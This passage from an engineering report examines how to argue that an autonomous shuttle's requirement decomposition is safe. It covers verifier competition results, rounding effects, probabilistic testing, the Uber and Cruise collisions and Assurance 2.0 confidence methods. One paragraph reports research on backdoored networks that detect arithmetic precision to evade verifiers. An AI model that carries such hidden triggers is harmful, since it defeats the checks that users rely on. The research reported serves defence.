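Thirteen tools entered VNN-COMP 2026, and the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It solved all 1,080 problems about small text classifiers, which have around 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and 91% of the rest.

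The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Safe advisory for a range of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label when some or all pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label when pixels change slightly | 127 | 33 | 200 |
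| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | Same label at a limit of 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label when pixels change | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | not comparable | At least one box still reports the object | 66 | 0 | 72 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner had no trouble with the largest network but failed to solve more than a third of the problems for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty depends on the type of network and how much the pixels may change.

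The network in the YOLO row is the closest to the shuttle's detector, and its 92% is impressive. However, the benchmark's designers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one, and the images are only 52 pixels wide. If the image from the previous section's example camera were shrunk to that width, an adult 50 m away would be about 2 pixels tall instead of 47.

The percentages also depend on who chose the problems. Entrants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count, and the winning team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 in the main track. Some designers removed problems that were too easy. A score of 94% therefore does not mean a verifier would settle 94% of the questions a vehicle maker might ask.

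Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers penalised eight of the thirteen tools for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, though they penalised the winner only once. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. But that benchmark's designers had removed the images with known counterexamples, which makes it a poor test for false proofs. The organisers also penalised ACT ten times on other benchmarks. A safety case should treat the 77 extra proofs with caution until another tool confirms them.

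Vibecheck came second. Two researchers built it in two months, mostly using the language model Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 problems without a penalty, which is some evidence that it works, but an assessor would probably still want a second verifier to repeat any result that a safety case depends on.

### From the proof to the computer in the vehicle

Most proofs assume the network calculates with exact real numbers, but the shuttle's computer rounds. In single precision, a common format with about seven significant digits, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format can't store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so its result can vary.

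Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic can be unsound for the network as it actually runs. They also build networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested missed these backdoors. An attacker has to plant such a backdoor, so it is mainly a concern when a team buys a network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust. In an honestly trained network, the differences between the exact and actual outputs should usually be tiny, but they matter when an output is very close to its limit.

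In a cruise-control benchmark with 50 problems, the winner of VNN-COMP reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least one problem, yet the organisers penalised neither. This is probably because the rules accept a counterexample that breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, without penalising a tool that reports a proof for the same problem. The rule is reasonable for a competition, but a safety engineer would want to know whether the property holds in the car.

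A team can reduce the problem by proving the property with a margin and by fixing the order of the arithmetic on the vehicle. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, where one can bound the rounding error.

Retraining changes a network more than rounding does. A proof applies to only one set of parameters, so the team has to run the verifier again after retraining. This takes minutes or hours for ACAS Xu but can take much longer for image networks. Kaulen, who contributed the two classifiers in the robustness table, ran 60,000 checks on six such networks, and 2,994 of them hit the limit of 1,000 seconds. Those timeouts alone used nearly 35 days of computing time, and retraining the networks would mean running all 60,000 checks again.

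Partial remedies exist. The competition's new file format can describe properties involving two networks, so a team could ask whether the retrained network's outputs ever differ from the old one's by more than a set amount. Some tools can also cover small changes to a network's parameters in a single proof, but ordinary retraining may well make larger changes.

### Assuming a contract for perception

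The cruise-control network in the closed-loop competition receives the true distance to the car in front, which a real car would have to estimate. A team can write a contract for the perception subsystem that specifies how accurate the estimate has to be. The proof then uses this contract in place of the detector and covers every output the contract allows.

The shuttle detector's contract requires a report by 15 m. On a dry road that leaves 2.15 m to spare, which the shuttle covers in 0.26 seconds, so the contract could allow reports up to 0.26 seconds late. The perception team's 0.2-second filter would use most of that time.

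This is a good way to derive a requirement on a learned component, because it replaces a threshold such as "accuracy of at least 0.93" with the largest error the rest of the system can tolerate. Closed-loop tools can already handle bounded errors of this kind. For example, one of the problems Sasaki and colleagues describe is a simple car model with a small unknown error in the acceleration.

The proof does not show that the detector satisfies the contract. That claim is P1 again, with better numbers. A learned detector will occasionally violate any contract that allows no exceptions. If it satisfies the contract on 95% of approaches, the proof covers only those approaches.

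### Probabilistic guarantees

For networks too large to verify fully, some tools give a probabilistic result instead. NNV and n2v, two entrants in VNN-COMP, use a statistical method called conformal inference. It runs the network on random inputs, measures how far the outputs are from a prediction, and sets a margin that has, for example, a 99% chance of covering the difference for a new input drawn the same way.

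A simpler calculation shows that this kind of guarantee can hold even when a detector always fails in a rare situation. Suppose the shuttle's detector succeeds on all of 3,000 randomly chosen approaches. The team can then state with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that 1 approach in 2,000 involves a wheelchair user at dusk, and that the detector misses all of these users but no one else. The team's statement is still true, because the overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000. There is also a 22% chance that the sample contains no such approach.

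The guarantee also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, so a sample taken in July gives no guarantee for November if the inputs have changed by then.

Sampling can also miss failures inside a precisely defined set. SobolBox, another entrant, runs a network on thousands of spread-out inputs and then searches near those that produced the most extreme outputs. Its developer accepts that its "holds" answers are not proofs. On a benchmark of 21 problems about generated images, other tools found 12 counterexamples and SobolBox found 10. The organisers penalised it on the two it missed, apparently because it had declared that those properties held.

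### Proofs over a model of the camera

Another approach makes the inputs physical again by putting a model of the camera in front of the network. That same benchmark connects an image generator to a network that estimates distance. The generator draws a scene from the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the rest of the image. The property to prove is that the estimated distance stays close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved it for 8 of the 21 problems and found counterexamples for 12.

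For the shuttle, a team could specify that the detector reports a pedestrian at every distance from 15 m to 16 m and for every setting of the other numbers. This is far closer to P1 than any condition on pixel changes, and the operator's route manager could understand it.

The proof then depends on the generator. If the generator was trained on photographs taken in sunny weather, it may have no setting that produces an image seen through a wet lens, in which case the proof will not cover wet lenses. Nobody can prove that the generator's images match what the real camera would see, so tests are needed to compare them.

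A geometric model relies less on learning. The MetaRoom benchmark starts from a dense three-dimensional scan of a room and calculates how the image changes as the camera moves. The winner settled 99 of its 100 problems, but the camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre in each direction. At that scale, covering one metre of the shuttle's approach to one pedestrian would take about 50,000 proofs, and those proofs would apply only to that pedestrian as scanned that day.

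### A verified monitor around an unverified network

A team can also leave the network unverified and add a simpler safeguard alongside it. For example, a runtime monitor could read a laser scanner (LiDAR) and apply the brakes if anything solid is within stopping distance. The monitor might need only a page of ordinary code, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. It doesn't need to recognise a pedestrian, so most of the semantic gap disappears, but the shuttle will also brake for harmless objects such as an empty cardboard box.

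Bloomfield and colleagues recommend considering such monitors to reduce the trust needed in a learned component. They also warn against assuming that the monitor and the component will fail independently. Heavy rain, for instance, can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

A proof that a monitor brakes whenever its sensor reports an obstacle would not cover obstacles the sensor fails to report. Bloomfield and colleagues describe such failures in their test vehicle, a golf cart with a learned detector and a LiDAR monitor, which was meant to brake for obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In laboratory tests, the LiDAR sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there or misjudged its distance. When the team moved the obstacle to where the LiDAR could detect it, the logs showed that the cart still stopped much later than it should have. They had not yet found the cause.

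Like the brake requirement, the monitor's threshold depends on road grip, so braking for anything within 13 m is provably enough only on a dry road.

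## System tests, simulation and accidents as checks on a decomposition

A test driver could expose the fault in the shuttle's requirements in an afternoon by wetting a track, putting a dummy in the shuttle's path and checking whether the shuttle stops. This tests the parent requirement, V1, on the assembled vehicle. The test doesn't depend on a formal model or on anyone's reading of the documents, but someone has to think of testing on a wet track.

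If the child requirements and domain assumptions together entail V1, the shuttle must stop in time whenever they all hold. If a shuttle fails to stop in time, either a component broke its requirement during that run, an assumption was false, or the child requirements were never sufficient. The team needs a log of the run to tell which, because a component can pass its own test and then behave differently in the vehicle.

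| Log of a failed stop | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian first reported at 11 m, everything else as required | The detector broke P1, so this run does not count against the decomposition |
| Report at 15 m, brakes on after 0.5 s, deceleration of 2.5 m/s² on a wet road | The assumption about road grip is false |
| Report at 15 m, brakes on after 0.5 s, deceleration of 4 m/s², speed of 35 km/h | A child requirement is missing, because nothing limits the speed |

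(In the second row the shuttle also broke B1 as written, but no brake could do better on that surface.)

A successful stop is harder to interpret. Suppose the detector usually reports pedestrians at 25 m. On the wet track the shuttle stops after 18.1 m, with nearly 7 m to spare, and V1 passes. The decomposition is still wrong, because P1 permits a detector that reports at 15 m, which is too late for an 18.1 m stop, and next year's cheaper camera might report that late. To test the decomposition rather than just the current components, the team has to hold each component at the limit its requirement allows, for example by delaying the detector's report until the pedestrian is 15 m away.

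SACE does not make such a test compulsory for every requirement. In its argument pattern, Hawkins and colleagues require only one of two kinds of support for the claim that a design addresses a requirement: evidence from that tier or further decomposition of the requirement. The safety process they assume around the pattern does include verification at each level of integration. A reviewer should therefore check whether the vehicle-level requirements have their own test results or are supported only by the requirements derived from them.

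### Simulation and hardware in the loop

Emergency stops on a track are slow and fairly expensive, so teams run most of their scenarios in simulation. For the shuttle, the steps would be roughly these:

1. List what can vary in service, such as the shuttle's speed, the road's grip and the distance at which a pedestrian appears.
2. Connect the shuttle's software to models of the vehicle, the sensors, the road and the pedestrian.
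3. Run the combinations and check each run against V1, not against P1, C1 and B1.
4. Investigate the failures, then repeat a sample of runs on a track to see whether the simulator was right.

It takes 5,824 runs to simulate every combination of speeds from 20 to 35 km/h in steps of 1 km/h, decelerations from 1.5 to 8 m/s² in steps of 0.5, and distances from 5 to 30 m in steps of 1 m. The stopping formula could predict many of the results, but a simulation can also include hills, a brake that takes time to build up pressure and a pedestrian who changes direction.

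In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real parts, such as the controller and the brake unit, to a computer that simulates the rest of the vehicle in real time. The test can reveal faults that appear only when the parts work together. For example, a controller that responds in 0.5 s on its own might take 0.8 s when the camera is sending data over the same network, which would lengthen the stopping distance on a dry road to 15.3 m.

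The weakness of both methods is that someone has to write the models. If the simulated road always allows 4 m/s², none of the runs will reveal the problem with rain. A simulator will also not reveal a mistake that it shares with the design document. A NASA training presentation describes a real case from around 1968, when the interface document for the Apollo lunar module and the simulator models contained the same error, so the descent engine swivelled in the wrong direction. The project had an integrated test and fixed the error before flight.

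The presentation's main subject is Genesis, a spacecraft that brought back samples of the solar wind in 2004. Its parachutes never opened because technicians, following the drawings, had installed the switches for sensing the capsule's deceleration upside down. NASA uses the accident to explain how an error can go undetected in a test programme that has no integrated test.

### Tests that inherit an omission

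Tests generated from a requirement miss whatever the requirement omits, as the Mars Polar Lander's unit tests did. Prokop (2023), in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, asks how testing only against the requirements or the existing code can reveal missing software.

Prokop, an engineer at NASA, collected 47 incidents since 1962 in which software behaved unexpectedly, most of them in aerospace. She judged that extra code could have prevented 36% of them. (The abstract gives 30%, but the results table and the conclusions give 36%.) Those incidents include cases of missing requirements, poor models of the real world and unexpected inputs. She suggests exposing such gaps with integration tests, hardware-in-the-loop tests and especially tests of abnormal scenarios, and recommends real sensors over simulated sensor data. These suggestions are reasonable, but she left it to later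 work to measure how many of the 47 incidents each kind of test would have prevented.

Tests of the parent requirement can also miss whatever that requirement omits. The aircraft at Warsaw would have passed a test that its spoilers never deploy in flight. Some test scenarios therefore need to come from outside the requirements, such as records of the route, earlier incidents or randomly generated inputs. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the listed scenarios with data from systems already in operation, because nobody can list every scenario on a city street.

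### How many successful trials are enough?

Some requirements set a maximum failure rate. Firesmith (2006), in *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems*, gives the example of a subway train that must not move with a door open more than once, on average, in 10,000 trips from one station to the next.

If a train fails on a proportion p of trips, and the trips are independent, the chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, the operator needs enough trips that a train failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

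0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

That is about 30,000 trips with no failures, or roughly 3/p. One failure raises the total to about 47,000. Even a train that is twice as good as required, failing once in 20,000 trips, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trips without a failure.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and representative of service. Suppose the shuttle team makes 300 emergency stops a day for 100 days, and each day's weather decides whether all 300 succeed. The team has 100 independent trials, not 30,000, and can claim only that the shuttle fails on fewer than 3% of days. More often, results from the same day are only partly correlated. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per day and ρ is the correlation between them. With 300 trials a day, even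 a correlation of 0.01 makes the 30,000 stops equivalent to about 7,500 independent trials, which supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,500.

Unrepresentative trials can be more misleading than dependent ones. If the team makes all 30,000 stops on a dry track, the result applies only to dry roads. If 10% of the emergency stops in service happen on wet roads and the shuttle fails every one of them, its failure rate is 1 in 10, and more dry stops will not reveal this. Simulated trials have the same problem, because even a million of them sample only what happens in the simulator.

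However, one wet stop is enough to expose the fault in the shuttle's decomposition. The calculation applies to rare, random failures, while a bad decomposition tends to fail every time some condition holds. A team that can run 1,000 stops will probably learn more about its decomposition by spreading them over many conditions than by repeating the same one.

### Two studies of what went wrong

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) is one of the few studies that trace a large set of software errors back to their causes. Robyn Lutz, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, examined errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classified 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. She traced each one from the fault in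 the program to the human error behind it, and then to the weakness in the process that made that error more likely.

In about half of the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software had the function it needed but performed it incorrectly. These and most other non-interface faults usually arose because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement, and nearly half of the safety-related errors of that type involved a missing requirement. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. These findings are consistent with intent being lost when a requirement passes from one tier to another, but Lutz's categories do not separate bad decompositions from requirements that were wrong at the top level.

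Lutz's study has the advantage of comparing safety-related errors with other errors, which came more often from the design phase. All the errors were caught before the software went into service, so the study is good evidence that integrated testing finds requirements errors, but it cannot show what share of them the tests found.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) studied incidents in industrial control systems. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) keeps the analysis from its first edition of 1995. It covers 34 incidents, 12 of which it describes in detail. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes as percentages, which correspond to the following counts:

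| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The 44% figure is a weak basis for a general claim, though people who write about requirements often quote it. Firesmith cites it as evidence that poor requirements cause a large percentage of accidents. HSE's aim was to raise awareness with instructive cases, not to draw a random sample. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. "Inadequate specification" also includes top-level requirements that nobody wrote or that were wrong from the start, so the share due to decomposition could be much smaller.

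Neither study includes decompositions that worked, because those produce no report. The studies therefore can't be used to calculate how often decomposition fails or to determine which methods make failure less likely. Suppose engineers use written satisfaction arguments for 1,000 decompositions, of which 10 fail, and plain trace links for 100, of which 5 fail. A collection of accident reports would contain twice as many failures from the first method, although its failure rate is one fifth of the other's. Prokop also included only incidents where different software could have changed the outcome, which adds a further selection effect.

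Such collections can suggest where to look. Lutz's results are a good reason to examine interfaces between teams, and HSE's seven incidents after commissioning are a good reason to recheck a decomposition when the system changes.

### The Uber collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting, and an operator sat in the driver's seat.

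According to Fortune (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so it had over 100 m to stop, and hard braking from that speed takes about 30 m. But the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. KPBS (2019) reported that it identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely. The software then delayed its response by one second, which Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms.

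The investigators wrote that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

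This paragraph interprets those NTSB findings. A condition seems to have been dropped when the requirement was broken down. Uber presumably wanted the car to avoid pedestrians anywhere, but the software was designed for people crossing only at crosswalks. The car might have passed a test that measured only how early its sensors detected an object, since 5.6 seconds was plenty. Like the shuttle's 0.2-second filter, the one-second delay seems to be a derived requirement that solved one team's problem but used up another team's margin.

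Uber had also allocated part of the duty to the operator, who was there to catch what the software missed. This assumed that someone who rarely has to act will keep watching the road. On this reading, the operator's inattention and the software's omission are compatible explanations of the accident, because the omission left the car's safety dependent on the operator.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

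On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then started moving again to pull over while she was underneath it.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the accident's technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, bases his analysis (2024) on their reports. The main technical evidence is Exponent's 86-page report, which the company under investigation paid for and which is public only in redacted form.

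Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the collision. The car then misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop where it was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph, that the pedestrian had dropped out of view of its laser scanner, and that the car failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

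This was partly a component failure, because the collision detector misclassified the collision, but the requirements may also have been at fault. After a collision, a car should avoid hurting anyone further. The rule "pull over after a side impact" uses the type of impact as a proxy for whether it is safe to move, but even a correct classification would not show that the space under the car was empty. Exponent's findings as reported do not show how Cruise derived the rule, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

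A parent-level test could have checked the outcome directly by placing a dummy low in front of the car and requiring that the car not move after contact. Beforehand, however, a team working from its list of child requirements would have had little reason to test a scenario that combined another driver, a second collision and a person the sensors could no longer detect.

### Reopening a decomposition after deployment

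The Cruise collision also led to a documented change in required behaviour. On 7 November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. In the notice, quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise said its collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary, including after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in its path. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the updated software.

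An update like this corrects one response. To re-examine the decomposition claim, a team would also have to find every other requirement that relies on the same assumption. For a car that moves after a collision, these could include requirements for its behaviour after hitting a cyclist or after a collision it fails to detect.

Field data can also reveal missing requirements, even when the existing ones are correct. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski (2003) studied changes that engineers made to the software requirements of seven spacecraft after launch in response to anomalies. Most of the changes added a requirement, either to handle a rare event or to compensate for hardware that had failed or turned out to be limited. Few corrected an existing requirement. The sample is small, and the laboratory that ran the study also kept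 the database of anomaly reports it used.

A team that monitors its assumptions can find a false one before it leads to an accident. The shuttle's safety argument depends on the road always allowing braking at 3.2 m/s². The operator could set a rule in advance that if any measurement on the route falls below that figure, it will treat the links between V1 and its children as suspect and run the shuttle at a lower speed until someone has rechecked them. Someone has to be responsible for applying this rule. Hawkins and colleagues leave safety management during operation outside the scope of SACE, so a safety case built only on that guidance could be complete when service begins without anyone being assigned to check the road after that.

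The shuttle's brake logs show how much grip the road has only when the shuttle brakes hard enough for the wheels to start slipping. A shuttle that brakes gently at 1 m/s² all autumn would record nothing unusual on a road that allows 2.5 m/s², and the operator might take those records as evidence that the assumption holds. A weekly friction test on the wettest part of the route would be more informative than months of ordinary driving.

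## Judging whether the combined evidence is enough

The shuttle's developers wrote its safety case, and the assessor will not repeat the work behind it. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the assessor's job as reviewing the developers' case, perhaps commissioning some independent analysis, and then accepting or rejecting the system. An assessor can also accept a system with restrictions, so one who doubts the evidence about wet roads could approve the shuttle for dry days only.

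To judge the decomposition claim, the assessor has to decide how much confidence the hazard requires, how much to trust each item of evidence, whether the items share weaknesses, and which objections remain unanswered.

### Four levels of confidence

Hawkins and Kelly make the required confidence depend on criticality. They grade criticality by how severe the hazard's outcome would be and how much the software contributes to it, after allowing for redundancy in other equipment. The four levels for a decomposition claim are:

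| Criticality | What the supplier must provide | Uncertainty that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Absolute assurance" that the more detailed design captures the requirements above it | None |
| High | All reasonably practicable steps to demonstrate this | Some, if it will not affect safe behaviour |
| Medium | Steps to demonstrate this | Some, if it is unlikely to affect safe behaviour |
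| Low | Steps to demonstrate this | Some, which could affect safe behaviour |

No combination of records, reviews, proofs and tests can reach the top level for a claim about a real street. A solver can prove that 12.85 m is less than 15 m, but the assumption about road grip needs measurements, which cover only the places and days measured. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that whether a formal specification does something useful "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument".

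The second level has a subtler problem, because a team can say that its remaining uncertainty will not affect safety only if it knows what it is uncertain about. A team that never thought of rain would feel no uncertainty about it. "All reasonably practicable steps" is easier to apply. For example, a wet-track test takes an afternoon, so a team that skipped it has not taken all such steps.

A team that cannot supply enough evidence can sometimes lower the criticality by adding an independent safeguard. The shuttle's LiDAR monitor might be such a safeguard for a detector that misses people. It would not help much with wet roads, because its braking threshold is based on the same assumed grip.

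### Trust in each item, and what the item can tell apart

Hawkins and Kelly grade the trustworthiness of each item of evidence by five factors, with the same standard for High and Medium criticality.

| Factor | Critical | High and Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate organisation | Separate department | Separate person |
| Personnel | Expert who knows how such systems have failed | Practitioner who needs no detailed supervision | Supervised practitioner, perhaps new to safety work |
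| Methodology | Objective reasoning that the method achieves its purpose | Objective acceptance criteria | Few or no objective criteria |
| Audit and review | Independent organisation checks that people followed the process | Independent department checks this | Self-check |
| Tools | Objective reasoning that the tool works correctly | Evidence that it works correctly | Little or no evidence |

It would be hard for a manual review to reach the top standard for methodology, because nobody can give objective reasons to expect reviewers to notice a missing assumption. A solver does better on methodology, but using one requires evidence that the solver itself is correct.

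An item of evidence can also score well on all five factors and yet be irrelevant to the decomposition claim. A separate organisation with expert staff and calibrated instruments could run the brake supplier's dry-track test, and the brakes would still pass even if the child requirements were inadequate in the rain.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, therefore recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of evidence e given the claim c with its probability given the opposite, ¬c:

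[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

As an illustration with made-up figures, suppose the claim is that the shuttle's child requirements are sufficient on wet roads. A pass in the dry-track test has a probability of 0.95 whether or not the claim is true, so the measure is 0. A complete trace table also scores 0. A wet-track stop with every component held at its limit might have a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, which gives 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer ratings of low, medium and high to numbers, and the question is just as useful in that form.

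### Weaknesses that overlap

In a proof, a solver catches small arithmetic errors that a reviewer would accept, while a reviewer can question ambiguous wording. But both can miss grip if the documents they start from do not mention it. A proof and a simulation share a weakness if they use the same friction figure, as do a detector's training and test results if the same annotators labelled both sets of images.

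In an illustrative example, two reviews of a set of decompositions each miss 40% of the flaws. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Now suppose that 30% of the flaws depend on the weather, which none of the documents mention, and that both reviews miss all of these. To miss 40% overall, each must also miss a seventh of the other flaws. Together they miss

0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)² = 0.314

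or about 31%. A third review with the same blind spot brings this down only to 30.2%. A wet-track test that finds half of the weather flaws, and nothing else, brings it down to 16%.

With the shared blind spot, 86% of each review's findings also appear in the other's, compared with 60% when the misses are independent. The assessor could easily mistake this greater overlap for a sign that the reviews were thorough.

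Tests and analysis cover each other's weaknesses better than two reviews do. A wet-track test can fail even if nobody listed grip as a variable, and a proof can cover speeds that nobody tested. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for n hours without failure has, with no other information, about a 50% chance of surviving another n. If there was already good reason to be 95% confident that the system had no critical faults, the same test makes it likely to run another 10n hours without a critical failure. But an argument that overlooked rain does not justify that 95% confidence.

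### Side claims and defeaters

Assurance 2.0, the approach that Bloomfield and Rushby have developed since 2020, gives the decomposition claim its own place in the argument. A decomposition step has a parent claim, several subclaims and a side claim, which records the conditions that make the step sound. For the shuttle they could be:

- **Parent claim:** The shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian in its path (V1).
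- **Subclaims:** The detector meets P1, the controller meets C1 and the brakes meet B1.
- **Side claim:** If all three do, the shuttle stops in time everywhere on the route, in all weather in which it runs.

The side claim is the decomposition claim. With this layout, the suppliers' test results can support only the subclaims, so the team has to find other evidence for the side claim or declare it an assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking the gap with a placeholder that amounts to "something missing here" while a design is still incomplete. In their argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) support a similar side claim by arguing that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

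Defeaters attack different parts of a step. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim is false. On a wet road the shuttle needs 18.1 m to stop.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. All three components could meet their requirements while the shuttle travels at 35 km/h.
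- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The friction measurements come from a dry test track.

The team can show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case finished when it is "indefeasible", meaning that everyone is confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. This stopping rule is demanding because the team can't list objections that nobody has thought of. To look for more objections, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a different team write a countercase, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Here, the countercase would argue that the shuttle does not stop in time.

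### Must the steps be deductive?

Bloomfield and Rushby want reasoning steps to be deductive, so that the subclaims and side claim together guarantee the parent claim. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes the usual approach as inductive, with subclaims that support the parent claim but do not guarantee it. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, also regards safety arguments as mostly inductive, because nobody can prove with absolute certainty that a real system is safe.

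Bloomfield and Rushby do not claim certainty either. They treat the premises as only plausible, so the conclusion is only plausible too. But they require the subclaims to do more than suggest the parent claim. Otherwise, they argue, either the step is wrong or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

A sceptic could reply that adding the side claim "these subclaims are enough" makes any step deductive but only moves the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby would count moving the doubt as a benefit, since the assessor then knows where to look. That seems right only if the side claim gives the assessor something specific to check, such as the two figures in "the road allows 3.21 m/s² and the shuttle never exceeds 30 km/h", rather than just stating that "the requirements are sufficient".

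In practice the two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests. In Hawkins's method, developers pause after each layer of the argument to look for challenges and deal with them before continuing. An engineer using either method would have to ask what could make the argument about the shuttle fail.

### Putting a number on confidence

In their earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby calculated confidence in a parent claim by multiplying the confidence in each claim below it. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident in each of the shuttle's three subclaims and 50% confident in the side claim. If these are independent, confidence in V1 is 0.99³ × 0.5, or 48.5%. Whether or not they are independent, it must lie between 47% and 50%. A team can use even rough numbers like these to decide where to focus its effort. Better brake tests that raise confidence in one subclaim to 99.9% would add less than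 half a percentage point to the total, while raising confidence in the side claim to 90% would bring the total to 87%.

Critics object that such numbers give a false sense of precision. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed methods. They altered the proposers' examples and found that every method could produce implausible results.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, for example, people understood "fair chance" in different ways. But Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their own multiplication rule for general use. Its results fall as an argument grows and depend little on the argument's content. Twenty independent claims, each held with 95% confidence, give a combined confidence of only 36%.

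In Bloomfield and Rushby's new method, the formula depends on why a step has several subclaims. For instance, subclaims that cover different circumstances need a different formula from subclaims that support the same point in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the method withstands Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but they invented it, and its inputs are still personal judgements. They continue to give priority to the argument's logic and the search for defeaters.

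*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can calculate a reliable absolute probability for a safety case. It still uses Assurance 2.0's numbers because they may help with comparisons.

A simpler measure counts defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means a team has resolved nine of the ten defeaters it identified. The count doesn't reflect how serious each defeater is. A team that resolved nine defeaters but not rain scores 9|10, while a team that listed three trivial objections and answered them scores 3|3.

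### Do these methods find real flaws?

The most relevant evidence comes from two industrial case studies. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues applied a set of argument patterns to a driverless off-road vehicle and to safety-critical aircraft software.

In the aircraft software, a safety monitor checks every critical output against formally defined safety properties. The team planned to test the monitor's smaller units against their design specification, and to check its code against annotations describing what the code should do. Neither activity would be evidence for the safety properties unless someone also demonstrated that the specification and the annotations captured those properties. The team found this gap in the decomposition claim fairly early in development, by working through the patterns.

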